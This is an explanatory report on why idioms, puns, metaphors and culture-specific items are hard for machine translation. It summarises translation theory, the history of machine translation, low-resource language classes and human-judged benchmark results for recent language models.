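# Idioms and Cultural Nuance as a Test of Machine Translation by Language Models, and the Expert-Labelled Data the Test Needs

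## What makes idioms and culture-bound expressions hard to translate?

Machine translation is the use of computer programs to translate text from one language into another. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word by training on huge collections of text, now do a growing share of this work. They translate plain prose well between widely written languages, but idioms, proverbs, puns and references to local customs are harder because understanding them takes knowledge that the words alone do not supply. A literal, word-for-word translation may read smoothly and still have the wrong meaning. To find out how often that happens, researchers need collections of such expressions whose meanings qualified people have supplied or checked.

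### Kinds of expression

A culture-bound expression is one that depends on knowledge shared within a community. The most studied kind is the idiom, a fixed phrase whose meaning a reader cannot work out from its individual words. In Orma, a language of Kenya, "I have your ear" means "I've heard of you", but an English reader would probably take it for a remark about listening. In Swahili, a man who "got a stove" has got married. Both examples come from Biblical eLearning's teaching notes for Bible translators, which trace the Swahili phrase to the idea of the wife as the family's cook.

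A proverb is a short, well-known sentence that expresses a piece of wisdom or a moral. *In Other Words*, Baker's textbook for translators, pairs the English "One good turn deserves another" with the French "À beau jeu, beau retour" ("a handsome action deserves a handsome return"). Baker separates proverbs from idioms because the meaning of a proverb is often fairly transparent, but Rasul (2018), in *Translation of Idioms across Languages*, counts every proverb as an idiom. This disagreement affects what a test contains. For example, Çavuşoğlu and Çöltekin (2026), in *An Idiom Benchmark for Turkish*, removed the proverbs from the list they compiled from dictionaries.

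A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, and a writer can invent a new one. Baker quotes a company's complaint that a British minister blocked its takeover bid "while he pushed another pony past the post". The Arabic translator kept the image of a race but replaced the pony with "another competitor". The French translator dropped the image and wrote that the minister had favoured another candidate.

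A pun uses two meanings at once. In an Egyptian joke from after the defeat of 1967, President Nasser has the names of the lost territories tattooed on his right arm. The punch line is that he will cut off the arm if Egypt gets them back. In Arabic, cutting off one's right arm is also an idiom for something that will never happen, much like "pigs might fly". A word-for-word English translation keeps only the literal meaning, so the joke is lost.

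A culture-specific item is a word for a thing, custom or institution that has no ready counterpart in the target culture. *Pipa*, the name of a Chinese lute, is one. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a good English translation of a Chinese sentence, "She is playing the pipa", with a bad one in which she is "picking at her banjo".

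Franco Aixelá (2013) argues in *Itens Culturais-Específicos em Tradução*, the Portuguese version of a 1996 essay, that a word is culture-specific only when it causes a problem in translating a given text between two given languages. The problem arises either because the thing does not exist in the target culture or because it has different associations there. The biblical lamb is easy to translate from Hebrew into English or Spanish, where it also stands for innocence and sacrifice, but it is a problem in Inuit languages, whose speakers traditionally had no sheep. April causes no trouble between English and Spanish when it is the month of a character's birthday, but it does in the opening line of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which calls April the cruellest month, because in Spain and Germany the month of flowers and lyric poetry is May.

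### Phrases with two readings

Linguists call a meaning compositional when it follows from the words and the grammar that joins them. "Kick the ball" has a compositional meaning, but "kick the bucket", in the sense of dying, does not, since nothing about kicking or buckets suggests death. The phrase can also be meant literally, and only the rest of the sentence shows which meaning is intended. "He kicked the bucket and milk ran across the floor" is about a pail, while "He kicked the bucket and left the farm to his sister" is about a death.

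Many idioms can also be read literally. For each of 200 Turkish idioms, Çavuşoğlu and Çöltekin tried to write one sentence using the figurative meaning and another using the literal one, and the literal sentence was implausible in only three cases. One of their idioms, *burnu sürtülmek*, literally means "to have one's nose scraped" and figuratively means "to learn a lesson the hard way". Turkish also expresses much of its grammar through word endings, so the same idiom takes many forms, and a program that searches for the dictionary form will miss most of them.

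Human translators face the same difficulty. Baker points out that the strangest idioms are often the easiest to recognise. "It's raining cats and dogs" cannot be literally true, and "by and large" breaks the rules of grammar, so a translator who does not know them can at least see that there is something to look up. Translators are more likely to miss an idiom that also makes sense literally. In American truckers' radio slang, a driver who pulls into a rest stop "to drain the radiator" is going to the toilet, but an outsider reading a passage about trucks and motorways would have no reason to suspect this.

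### The translator's options

Baker's catalogue of ways to handle an idiom comes from the work of practising translators. The main ones can be tried on the sentence "He will finally pay you back when pigs fly." *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) pairs it with a literal French translation and an idiomatic one, which conveys the figurative sense in natural French. The other three French versions below are illustrations.

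| Option | French version | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent idiom | *Il te remboursera enfin quand les poules auront des dents* ("when hens have teeth") | The meaning, the mockery, an absurd animal | The pigs |
| Paraphrase | *Il ne te remboursera jamais* ("he will never pay you back") | The meaning | The joke and the informal tone |
| Literal rendering | *Il te remboursera enfin quand les cochons voleront* | The image, from which a reader may guess the meaning | The ring of a familiar phrase |
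| Borrowing with explanation | *Il te remboursera « when pigs fly », comme disent les Anglais, c'est-à-dire jamais* ("as the English say, that is, never") | The meaning and the original words | Brevity and timing |
| Omission | *Il te remboursera enfin* ("he will finally pay you back") | The grammar | The meaning, which becomes its opposite |

The literal version works fairly well here because flying pigs are obviously impossible. The dataset of Marmonier and colleagues also contains a literal Spanish translation of "That name doesn't ring a bell", in which the name does not touch a bell. Few Spanish readers would work out that it means "I don't recognise it".

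Translators can sometimes use an equivalent idiom, and many languages have one for this sentence. Rasul lists Arabic "when roosters lay eggs", Kurdish "when a month has no Saturday" and Turkish "when snow turns red". Other idioms have only partial equivalents. English speakers can say that a person or a place has gone to the dogs, but the similar German idiom applies only to people and often means that they die. To skate on thin ice is to take a risk oneself, whereas the similar Serbian phrase is about pulling someone else onto the ice. An idiom with the right meaning can also have the wrong tone. Baker notes that Arabic and Chinese writers tend to avoid idioms in formal prose.

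When the target language has no good match for an idiom, paraphrase is by far the most common solution. Rasul translates "I feel under the weather" into Arabic, French, Kurdish, Persian and Turkish, and all five versions say plainly that the speaker is unwell. Translators can also make up for a loss elsewhere in the text, which Baker calls compensation. The English translators of the *Astérix* comics could not reproduce some of the French puns, so they added new English puns in other frames. Anyone checking those books frame by frame would record a missing pun in one place and a joke with no counterpart in the French in another.

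Leaving out an idiom can change what a speaker appears to think. Barham Salih, then prime minister of Iraq's Kurdistan region, told the *Washington Post* that "you can never say never" and that every Kurd deep down yearns for independence. The Kurdish outlet Xendan could easily have paraphrased the idiom, but Rasul reports that it left the idiom out, so its readers saw the statement about independence without the cautious remark before it.

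Rasul also disputes that borrowing an idiom whole is a real option. Baker's only example is "Out of this World", a gallery name that a Manchester museum left in English in leaflets in five other languages. The objection is fair for idioms, but borrowing is routine for culture-specific items. Franco Aixelá places it at one end of a scale that runs from conserving the foreign item to replacing it, with examples mostly from Spanish translations of Dashiell Hammett's *The Maltese Falcon*. At the conserving end, a translator may repeat the name (Seattle) or translate the word but keep the foreign thing (*pulgada* for "inch", a unit that Spain does not use). The translator may also add a footnote saying that Arnold Rothstein was a famous gangster, or put the explanation in the text, so that "St. Mark" becomes "Hotel St. Mark". Towards the other end, an American football becomes a rugby ball, a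 Chesterfield becomes a sofa, and a dollar becomes a *duro*, a Spanish coin. Translators also delete some items, as when the "dark Cadillac sedan" becomes just a dark Cadillac.

### When a literal rendering is right

Some idioms can be translated word for word. "The lion's share" has the same form and meaning in Arabic, French, Kurdish, Persian and Turkish. Rasul traces it to a fable by Aesop and argues that other languages borrowed it from Greek by calque, which means translating a foreign phrase word for word. Marmonier and colleagues add that languages can also share an idiom because they inherited it from a common ancestor language, or by coincidence, but they regard all such cases as exceptions.

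Idioms can also mislead when their literal wording is the same in two languages but their meaning differs. In English, to pull someone's leg is to tease them by telling them something untrue. In several Arabic dialects, the same words mean to trick a person into revealing a secret, and the French *tirer la jambe* means to drag one's steps.

Translators may also want readers to see the foreign image. The linguist Peter Newmark distinguished semantic translation, which stays close to the meaning and content of the source, from communicative translation, which aims to sound natural to the new reader. When a friend walks in just as his name is mentioned, a Chinese speaker says "speak of Cao Cao, and Cao Cao arrives", referring to a warlord of the second and third centuries. Yuan and colleagues give "speak of the devil" as the better English version. It is better in a modern conversation, but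 it would be out of place in a historical novel with Cao Cao as a character. The best choice can also change as readers' knowledge changes. Franco Aixelá reports that early German translators of one work replaced the American "saloon" with a local equivalent, while the two most recent ones kept the word.

A literal translation is a mistake only if the reader misses the meaning or the text's purpose called for natural wording. Literality bias is the tendency of a model to translate figurative expressions literally, or of a scoring program to score literal translations of them higher. It is a fault because it operates whether or not either condition is met.

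### From phrase dictionaries to language models

Idioms were already a standard objection to machine translation in June 1952, when Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organised the first conference on the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Hutchins, 1997). Bar-Hillel (1952) set out to answer this objection in *The Treatment of "idioms" by a Translating Machine*. He defined a sentence as idiomatic for a machine if the machine's dictionary and grammar rules yield no satisfactory translation, which means that improving the dictionary can eliminate the idiom. His example was the German *Es gibt einen Unterschied* ("there is a difference"), which is word for word "it gives a difference". Listing "is" as a possible translation of *gibt* would fix that sentence but ruin others, such as *sie gibt eine Puppe* ("she gives a doll"), which could come out as "she is a doll". A separate dictionary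 of phrases, which the machine would consult first, avoids this problem.

The remaining problem was the number of idioms. Another participant, Bull, guessed that a thousand idioms would fix 90% of the sentences that word-by-word translation left unsatisfactory. Bar-Hillel was more worried about the idioms missing from the dictionary. He said that the person correcting the output would notice gibberish, but that some literal translations would "make sense but the wrong sense", and the corrector would have no way to tell. By 1959 he had concluded, in his *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States and Great Britain*, that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable aim.

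The neural translation systems of the 2010s did not use hand-written dictionaries. Engineers trained them on sentences paired with their translations, typically millions of pairs, and the systems usually translated one sentence at a time. They learned little about idioms that were rare in those pairs. A large language model is trained mostly on ordinary writing without a paired translation, so its training text may contain thousands of uses and explanations of "when pigs fly" but no translation of it. Users can also ask for a translation in plain words and include the surrounding paragraphs or a note on tone. Marmonier and colleagues attribute the marked improvement on figurative language to the volume of training text and the size of the models. However, nobody can look up whether a model contains an idiom, as Bar-Hillel could have done with his phrase dictionary, so the model has to be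 tested.

### Low-resource languages

Learning from ordinary text is less of an advantage where little text exists. A low-resource language is a language or dialect with little digital text and few translated texts for training and testing models. The usual measure comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). NLP is natural language processing, the computer handling of human language. The paper sorted nearly 2,500 languages by their number of Wikipedia pages, as a measure of raw text, and their number of entries in two large dataset catalogues, as a measure of labelled data (text to which people have added information such as translations).

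| Class | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | Almost none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
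| 4, Underdogs | Much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, Winners | Plenty of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Joshi and colleagues count languages in classes 0 to 2 as having limited or no data. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) places most low-resource languages in classes 0 to 3, and proposes measuring raw text using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead of Wikipedia. The sorting is rough in places. For example, *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) restates the classes and gives Slovene, the national language of an EU member state, as an example of class 0.

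The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much data exists for it. In the 2020 study, Dutch had about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while Somali had 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles. Amharic, with 22 million speakers, and Swahili, with 18 million, are in class 2 with Irish, which has far fewer. Cherokee and Kalaallisut are both in class 1, but *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) gives Cherokee some 2,000 speakers and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, about 50,000. The paper reviewed 150 papers and found little agreement on what "low-resource" means. Lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, but some papers cited a shortage of linguists or communities without access to computers.

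Even the Wikipedia count probably overstates how much text a language has that contains idioms and proverbs, since encyclopedia articles are factual prose and people use idioms mostly when they talk, joke and tell stories. According to one of the 150 papers, the material that speakers in many Indigenous communities value most comes from elders, who may have the least access to the technology that would record it.

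## How well do language models translate idioms and cultural references?

The most reliable way to find out how well a model translates is to have people who know both languages judge its output. Studies that do this broadly agree that models translate references to holidays and everyday customs fairly well, and idioms and puns less well. Their results can't be combined into one error rate, because the studies used different languages, texts and standards of judgement. Nearly all of them also tested models that developers have since replaced, so there is little evidence on the models of late 2026. For example, *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 28% of GPT-4's idiom translations, but GPT-4 dates from 2023.

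### Idioms compared with other cultural references

The broadest comparison, *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, February 2026), had seven language models translate five English marketing emails into 15 languages. One email, from a cheese shop, had the subject line "Will you brie mine?", a Valentine's Day pun on "Will you be mine?" The models often translated it as "be my cheese", which is grammatical but neither romantic nor funny.

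Five native speakers of each language, all living in the country the translation was meant for, rated each email as a whole and 25 marked phrases within the emails. A 0 meant a serious failure that would confuse or offend a customer, and a 3 meant a translation close to natural, native writing. The 75 raters each scored 25 phrases from each of seven models, for a total of 13,125 phrase ratings.

| Kind of phrase | Phrases tested | Examples | Mean rating out of 3 |
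|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 4 | Labor Day, Valentine's Day | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts | 13 | koozies, swipe right, birthday present | 2.19 |
| Idioms | 4 | icing on the cake, cat's pajamas | 1.65 |
| Puns | 4 | scent-sational, feline good | 1.45 |

These means cover only the phrases that a model translated. Raters separately marked phrases that the model left in English, which happened most often with idioms. The difference between idioms and puns was small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between these two groups and the other two was not.

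The idiom score is based on only four phrases, and two of them are doubtful examples. "Sugar, spice, and everything nice" is a line from a nursery rhyme, and "summer comes alive" is closer to a metaphor. The cultural concepts included "full throttle", which many people would call an idiom, and "Happy Birthday", which is easy to translate into almost any language. Sorting the phrases differently could narrow or widen the gap.

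The choice of phrases also mattered more than the choice of raters. Van Doren and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate a standard deviation of 1.76 between phrases and 0.70 between raters. Adding more idioms would therefore make the idiom result much more reliable, while adding more raters would help little.

For the emails as a whole, GPT-5 had the highest mean score (2.10), followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (1.97) and Mistral Medium 3.1 (1.84). DeepSeek V3.1, gpt-oss 120B and Llama 4 scored between 1.47 and 1.72. Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, a much smaller model, came last with 1.09 and did worst in Urdu, Swahili and Afrikaans. On average, raters thus found even GPT-5's emails usable but slightly odd. Marketing emails are also hard to translate because advertisers pack them with wordplay.

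Some culture-specific items are harder to translate than others. In April 2026, Yuan and colleagues published a benchmark of sentences from novels such as *Don Quixote*, *Anna Karenina* and *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, with 12 translation directions among English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. They scored translations on a seven-point scale for five qualities, two of which directly concern culture-specific items. Accuracy in context measures whether the translation keeps the author's intended meaning, and cultural adaptation measures whether it suits readers in the target culture.

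| Kind of item | Accuracy in context | Cultural adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Geography and ecology | 5.03 | 5.30 |
| Organisations and institutions | 4.88 | 5.05 |
| Material culture | 4.64 | 4.85 |
| Social life and customs | 4.58 | 4.83 |
| Language symbols | 4.39 | 4.73 |

The items called language symbols ranked last, much as idioms and puns did in the marketing emails. They are abstract, and their meaning does not follow from their words. The names of places and species, by contrast, mostly have established translations that a model can learn.

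These scores came from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, not from people. As a check, two professional bilingual annotators scored 100 translations in each direction, and the model's ranking matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched each other. The comparison with the model excluded translations on which the annotators differed by more than two points, so it probably overstates the model's agreement with them somewhat. Another reason for caution is that GPT-4 averaged 5.14 across all directions, almost the same as the much newer Grok-4.1 (5.18) and more than GPT-4o (4.96). Either idiomatic skill had barely improved in more than two years or the scoring could not separate one good translation from another. The scores do separate strong systems from weak ones. Google Translate averaged 4.50, and NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta that covers about 200 languages, averaged 3.10.

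Yuan and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test whether several open models could identify the right translation of each item. Translations by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B averaged 5.11 for accuracy on sentences where it answered every question correctly, and 4.52 on the rest. But some of its translations were poor even when it had picked the right answer. A model translating a page has to spot the item and produce the right wording itself, whereas a multiple-choice question gives it both.

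Instructions made a modest difference. When the prompt asked for a natural version suited to the target culture, GPT-4o's naturalness score rose from 4.61 to 4.94, but its score for preserving the original content fell from 5.10 to 4.94. Without such a prompt, most models' output was closer to what Newmark called semantic translation.

### How idiom translations go wrong

An average rating does not show what kind of mistake a model made. For this purpose, Yang and colleagues created IdiomEval, a scheme for classifying errors in translations of Chinese idioms, which they published in August 2025. It has seven types of error:

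- mistranslation, where the meaning is wrong
- literal translation, where the wording fits the sentence but misses the figurative meaning
- partial translation, where some of the idiom is missing
- no translation, where all of its meaning is missing
- addition of irrelevant content
- repetition of the same content
- unnatural wording, where the meaning is clear but the phrasing is poor

One literal translation rendered the words of a speaker who had lived in poverty as "I have no merits in this life". Bar-Hillel worried about this sort of plausible error in 1952. In another example, the idiom was not translated at all. A Chinese report said that a plane flying from Bloemfontein to Pretoria was carrying four passengers, not counting a snake, which the report called an uninvited guest. The English version left out the idiom and counted the snake among the passengers.

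The researchers took 25 Chinese texts from each of four sources: news sites, general web pages, Wikipedia and the social network Weibo. Nine systems each translated all 100 texts into English, producing 900 translations. Three native Chinese speakers fluent in English judged each translation and, by majority vote, found errors in 452.

GPT-4 did best, with errors in 28% of its translations, but OpenAI has long since replaced it with newer models. The figure is also not an error rate for ordinary Chinese, because the researchers drew equal numbers of texts from five bands of idiom frequency, down to idioms that never appeared in their older sample of text. This gave rare idioms as much weight as common ones.

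The results also depended on the source of the text. GPT-4 and GPT-4o translated more than 80% of idioms well in news, but only about 60% on social media and 50% on web pages. Each source had 25 texts, so a single translation shifts these figures by four percentage points, and the exact gaps are unreliable. Yang and colleagues suggest that people writing online use idioms in new ways, which would leave a model with fewer examples to learn from.

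The systems made different kinds of errors. When GPT-4 and GPT-4o made errors, they mostly gave a wrong meaning or translated only part of the idiom. Google Translate, which at the time did not use Google's Gemini models for idioms, translated 36% of the social media idioms literally. An older multilingual model, mT0, left out at least 40% of the idioms in Wikipedia texts.

An idiom is easier to translate if the other language has a similar one. Gašparović, Brala Vukanović and Brkić Bakarić (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy of AI-Generated Idiom Translations*, tested this with 72 English and 72 Croatian idioms, sorted into three equal groups. The first group had complete equivalents. For example, English and Croatian speakers both say that a dreamer's head is in the clouds. The second had partial equivalents, such as "to wear one's heart on one's sleeve", which in Croatian becomes carrying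 one's heart on the palm of one's hand. The third had no similar counterparts, as with "hold your horses", which the researchers pair with a Croatian phrase about stepping on the ball.

They ran the test on the free version of ChatGPT in May 2024, when it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and again in November 2024, when it used GPT-4o. The table shows how many of the 24 idioms in each group ChatGPT translated correctly in passages from the web, as judged by a professional translator.

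| Equivalent in the other language | English to Croatian, GPT-3.5 Turbo | English to Croatian, GPT-4o | Croatian to English, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Croatian to English, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18 | 18 | 23 | 21 |
| Partial | 17 | 12 | 22 | 18 |
| None | 14 | 11 | 20 | 14 |

Both models did worse as the equivalents became more distant, and both did better into English than into Croatian. Surprisingly, GPT-4o, the newer model, did worse overall than GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated "on cloud nine" with the Croatian idiom "in seventh heaven", but GPT-4o put the speaker in a ninth heaven, which means nothing in Croatian. For "once in a blue moon", GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "rarely" and GPT-4o wrote about a blue moon. But when the researchers gave the models English idioms on their own, GPT-4o did better on the 24 without equivalents, getting 15 right while GPT-3.5 Turbo got 11.

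The decline was statistically significant in both directions. However, one translator made all the judgements, and the researchers do not claim that newer models generally translate idioms less well. The results support the narrower conclusion that a model that is better overall can be worse at idioms in a particular language, and that only a new test will reveal this. Surrounding text made little difference in this study, even though a human translator would rely on it to recognise an idiom.

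Finding an equivalent idiom is harder for a model than conveying the meaning. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) asked models for an idiom in another language with the same meaning, checked 86 answers by hand, and judged 35 (41%) correct. This figure doesn't measure translation accuracy, because a translator can also paraphrase.

### Metaphors

Studies of metaphor are fewer and older. *MMTE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared translations of 315 English sentences containing a metaphorical verb, such as "The scream pierced the night", with translations of 332 literal sentences. Google Translate, the Chinese service Youdao, the open-source Opus-MT and GPT-4o translated the sentences into Chinese and Italian. Eighteen linguistics students, each a native speaker of Chinese or Italian, rated the translations out of 5, with three people judging each sentence.

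The metaphorical sentences scored lower than the literal ones in all eight combinations of system and language, by 0.06 to 0.27 points. In Italian, GPT-4o averaged 4.28 for metaphorical sentences and 4.55 for literal ones. Some individual failures were worse than these averages suggest. In translating a sentence about a senator who "steamrollered the bill to defeat", Opus-MT used the Italian word for a restaurant bill and described the senator flattening it with a roller. GPT-4o wrote that the senator tore the draft law to pieces, which changes the image but keeps the sense.

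Translations that kept both the image and the meaning scored even higher than the literal sentences. But a translation could only enter that group if it conveyed the right meaning, so the result does not prove that shared metaphors are easy to translate. The test sentences were also short dictionary examples, and many of the metaphors, such as tasting freedom, are so common that speakers barely notice them. Invented metaphors, like the minister's pony in Baker's textbook, would be a harder test.

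A later study, *Translating (Metaphors) in the Age of AI* (2025), looked at Google Translate, ChatGPT and the online dictionary Glosbe as tools for English students at the University of Rijeka in Croatia. It reports frequent inaccuracies in the tools' translations of metaphors. Neither study covers a model released in 2026.

### Puns

To translate a pun, a translator needs a word or phrase in the target language that also has two suitable meanings. For the English joke that old photographers never die, they just lose their focus, a French translator can write that they no longer have any *objectifs*, which means both camera lenses and goals. Sometimes a literal translation works because both languages happen to have the same double meaning. For example, the pun that scientists let us see the sun "in a different light" works in both French and English.

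*Puns Lost in Translation* (Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps, 2026) brings together several years of results from JOKER, a research competition on humour. Native French speakers trained as translators checked whether each French version kept the meaning of the English joke and contained wordplay. A translation counted as successful if it did both.

The 2023 entries produced 13,755 translations, of which about 17% succeeded. Those systems translated literally, so their successes presumably came mostly from puns that happen to work in both languages. In 2025, most teams' best entries succeeded in 25% to 41% of the cases that people checked. One team's system succeeded on 79% of the 2025 sample and 77% of a separate set of puns from the earlier data.

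The winning team built its system for puns. The system used several AI agents on each joke and a component that compared the sound and meaning of words, and the team trained it on examples from the organisers. Someone who just asks a chatbot to translate a joke would probably succeed less often. In the 2025 sample, 97% of the system's translations contained wordplay, so most of its failures were French jokes whose meaning differed from that of the English ones.

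The samples were small, at no more than 50 translations per entry in 2025, and at first one person judged each machine translation. The jokes also came without context and often followed stock patterns. In a novel or film, the surrounding story limits which new pun a translator can use, although it also lets the translator compensate, as in *Astérix*.

### Spoken idioms

Speech adds another chance for error because the system has to recognise the words before it can interpret the idiom. *It's Not a Walk in the Park!* (Zaitova, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) compares text and speech translation from German and Russian into English. For each source language, it uses 250 sentences with idioms that need a non-literal translation and 250 from news commentary. In one German example, a project is still "in the children's shoes", meaning in its infancy.

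Two people judged samples of 50 translations from each system. They found that most news sentences were translated correctly from both text and speech. All the systems translated many idioms literally, and the speech systems generally did worse on idioms than the text systems. This human check covered OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and two Meta translation models, SeamlessM4T and NLLB, none of which is a general-purpose language model.

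The researchers tested two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, but scored their translations only with COMET, a program that predicts how people would rate a translation. DeepSeek-V3 had the best COMET scores for idioms. Whisper's score for German fell from 0.844 on news to 0.640 on idioms. Systems that transcribed the speech before translating it mostly scored higher than those that translated the speech directly into English, but lower than systems given the written sentence. This suggests that speech recognition errors were only part of the problem.

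All the recordings used clear, consistent synthetic female voices. Real conversation, with background noise and interruptions, would probably be harder. But a real speaker's tone can hint that a remark is not literal, and the synthetic voices may have lacked such hints.

### Newer systems

Developers have worked on the problem since most of these tests were run. On 12 December 2025 Google announced that Google Translate would use its Gemini models to improve translations of idioms, slang and local expressions. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, gave the example "he announced it right before me and really stole my thunder". The new Spanish translation means that he stole all the limelight. For German, heise's *Google integrates AI into Translate and expands learning tool* contrasts the literal "steals my thunder" with the new idiomatic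 translation, which refers to stealing someone's show. In an initial test, heise found the upgrade on the Google Translate website but not yet in Google's search results.

The upgrade began in the United States and India and covered translation between English and nearly 20 languages, including Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and German. Yao published no test results for idioms, and the claim of leading quality referred to a general translation benchmark, so the size of the improvement for idioms is unknown. The earlier finding that Google Translate translated 36% of Chinese social media idioms literally may no longer hold.

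Models change faster than researchers can test them with human judges. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, which appeared in July 2026, used human judges to evaluate Japanese translations of 500 passages from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. The eight models tested included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025. No model released in the second half of 2026 seems to have a human-judged error rate for ordinary idioms.

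Recent models still make mistakes that a person would avoid. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 difficult examples in 109 languages, collected from people who had seen leading models fail on them. One is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both used a Czech word for female nurses, although the holders of a men's record must be men. Because contributors deliberately looked for failures, the collection cannot show how common such errors are.

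The study closest to a test of the latest models on culture-bound expressions is *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, November 2026). It examines lines from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote in daily life. For example, someone with a shaky business deal might say "vague doubts torment me", and listeners laugh because they recognise the pompous line from a 1973 film. Rather than choosing the lines themselves, the researchers took 71 favourites from online polls in which between 264 and 530 people had voted on each film.

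Several generations of models translated the full subtitles with and without short notes explaining why each famous line was difficult and what people use it to convey. A language model drafted the notes, and a human expert accepted, corrected or rejected them. Older models improved a little with the notes. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest translators in the study, improved much more, and human judges rated GPT-6 Sol's translations close to the approved reference translations on most of the films.

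In one film, a kindly kindergarten director plays the wolf in a children's show and introduces himself with a menacing rhyme about piglets. Without a note, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that the wolf knew "a thing or two about piglets", which is accurate but does not rhyme. With the note, it wrote a rhyming couplet that ended "and piglets? Oh, I know my stuff!" The approved reference does not rhyme either, so the couplet is arguably better than the standard the judges used. A model drafted both the references and the notes, and an expert vetted them. A top literary translator might have written better references.

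Without this help, the models often translated the famous lines as ordinary dialogue. Current models with web search could find most of the lines, but their own explanations improved the translations less than the human-checked ones did. This fits the multiple-choice results for the novels, where models also did better once someone had pointed out the difficult item. Ordinary users are unlikely to supply such a note, and those who do not know the source language could not write one.

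## Why do models translate idioms word for word?

To translate an idiom well, a system has to recognise that the phrase may be an idiom, work out from context whether it is meant figuratively, recall the figurative meaning, and find natural wording for it in the target language. When a translation is literal, the most likely cause is that the model could not recall the meaning. Researchers have tested this by giving models the meaning. In the clearest experiment, which used a small model, this cut literal translations from about a third of the answers to 3%. The same kind of help hardly changed the translations of a much stronger model, which seems to have already learned most common English and Chinese idioms.

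### Where a translation can go wrong

The two sentences about kicking a bucket can illustrate each failure. A good French translation of the sentence about the farm is *Il a cassé sa pipe et a laissé la ferme à sa sœur*, because the French idiom for dying is "to break one's pipe". The faulty versions below are illustrations, not the output of a real system.

| What fails | English sentence | Faulty French version | What it says about him |
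|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the idiom | He kicked the bucket and left the farm to his sister | *Il a donné un coup de pied dans le seau et a laissé la ferme à sa sœur* | He kicked a pail |
| Choosing the reading | He kicked the bucket and milk ran across the floor | *Il est mort et le lait a coulé sur le sol* | He died |
| Recalling the meaning | He kicked the bucket and left the farm to his sister | *Il s'est mis en colère et a laissé la ferme à sa sœur* | He lost his temper |
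| Finding the wording | He kicked the bucket and left the farm to his sister | *Il a cessé d'exister et a laissé la ferme à sa sœur* | He "ceased to exist", which has the right meaning but sounds odd |

Readers cannot always tell from the output which failure caused it. A system may write about a pail because it recognises the idiom but does not know what it means, or because it wrongly chooses the literal reading. The list describes what a good translation requires, but a language model does not necessarily work through these tasks in order.

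Translation systems can fail in different ways on the same idiom. *Large Language Models for Persian ↔ English Idiom Translation* (Rezaeimanesh, Hosseini and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a Persian sentence about a man who reveals the speaker's secrets to everyone he meets. The idiom's literal wording involves throwing something onto a circle, and Google Translate wrote that he "threw everyone on the circle". GPT-3.5 got the meaning right when asked only for a translation. When asked to identify the idiom, replace it with plain words and then translate, it treated the phrase as figurative but gave it the wrong meaning, writing that "he betrayed everyone and turned against all".

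When translating from English into Persian, the problem was wording. In one sentence, a woman's children were "driving her up the wall". GPT-3.5 interpreted the idiom correctly, but its Persian translation described the children as "hitting her nerves", which the researchers considered unnatural.

### What happens inside the models

Researchers first looked for the cause in the specialised translation systems that came before language models. Such a system has an encoder, which converts the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the translation from those numbers. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer Be Too Compositional?*, studied systems that translated from English into seven European languages. When a system translated an idiom non-literally, its encoder had tied the idiom's words more closely to one another and less closely to the rest of the sentence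 than when it translated one literally, as if the idiom were a single long word. The encoders' tendency to treat idioms as ordinary combinations of words therefore helps to explain the literal translations.

In *Crossing the Threshold* (2023), Liu, Chaudhary and Neubig tried two remedies. They gave more weight in training to sentences that probably contained idioms, and they had the system look up similar examples while translating. Donthi, Spencer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Abilities in Idiomatic Translation*, report that this work improved translations of idiomatic sentences and slightly improved ordinary ones, but that it covered few languages and relied heavily on good training data.

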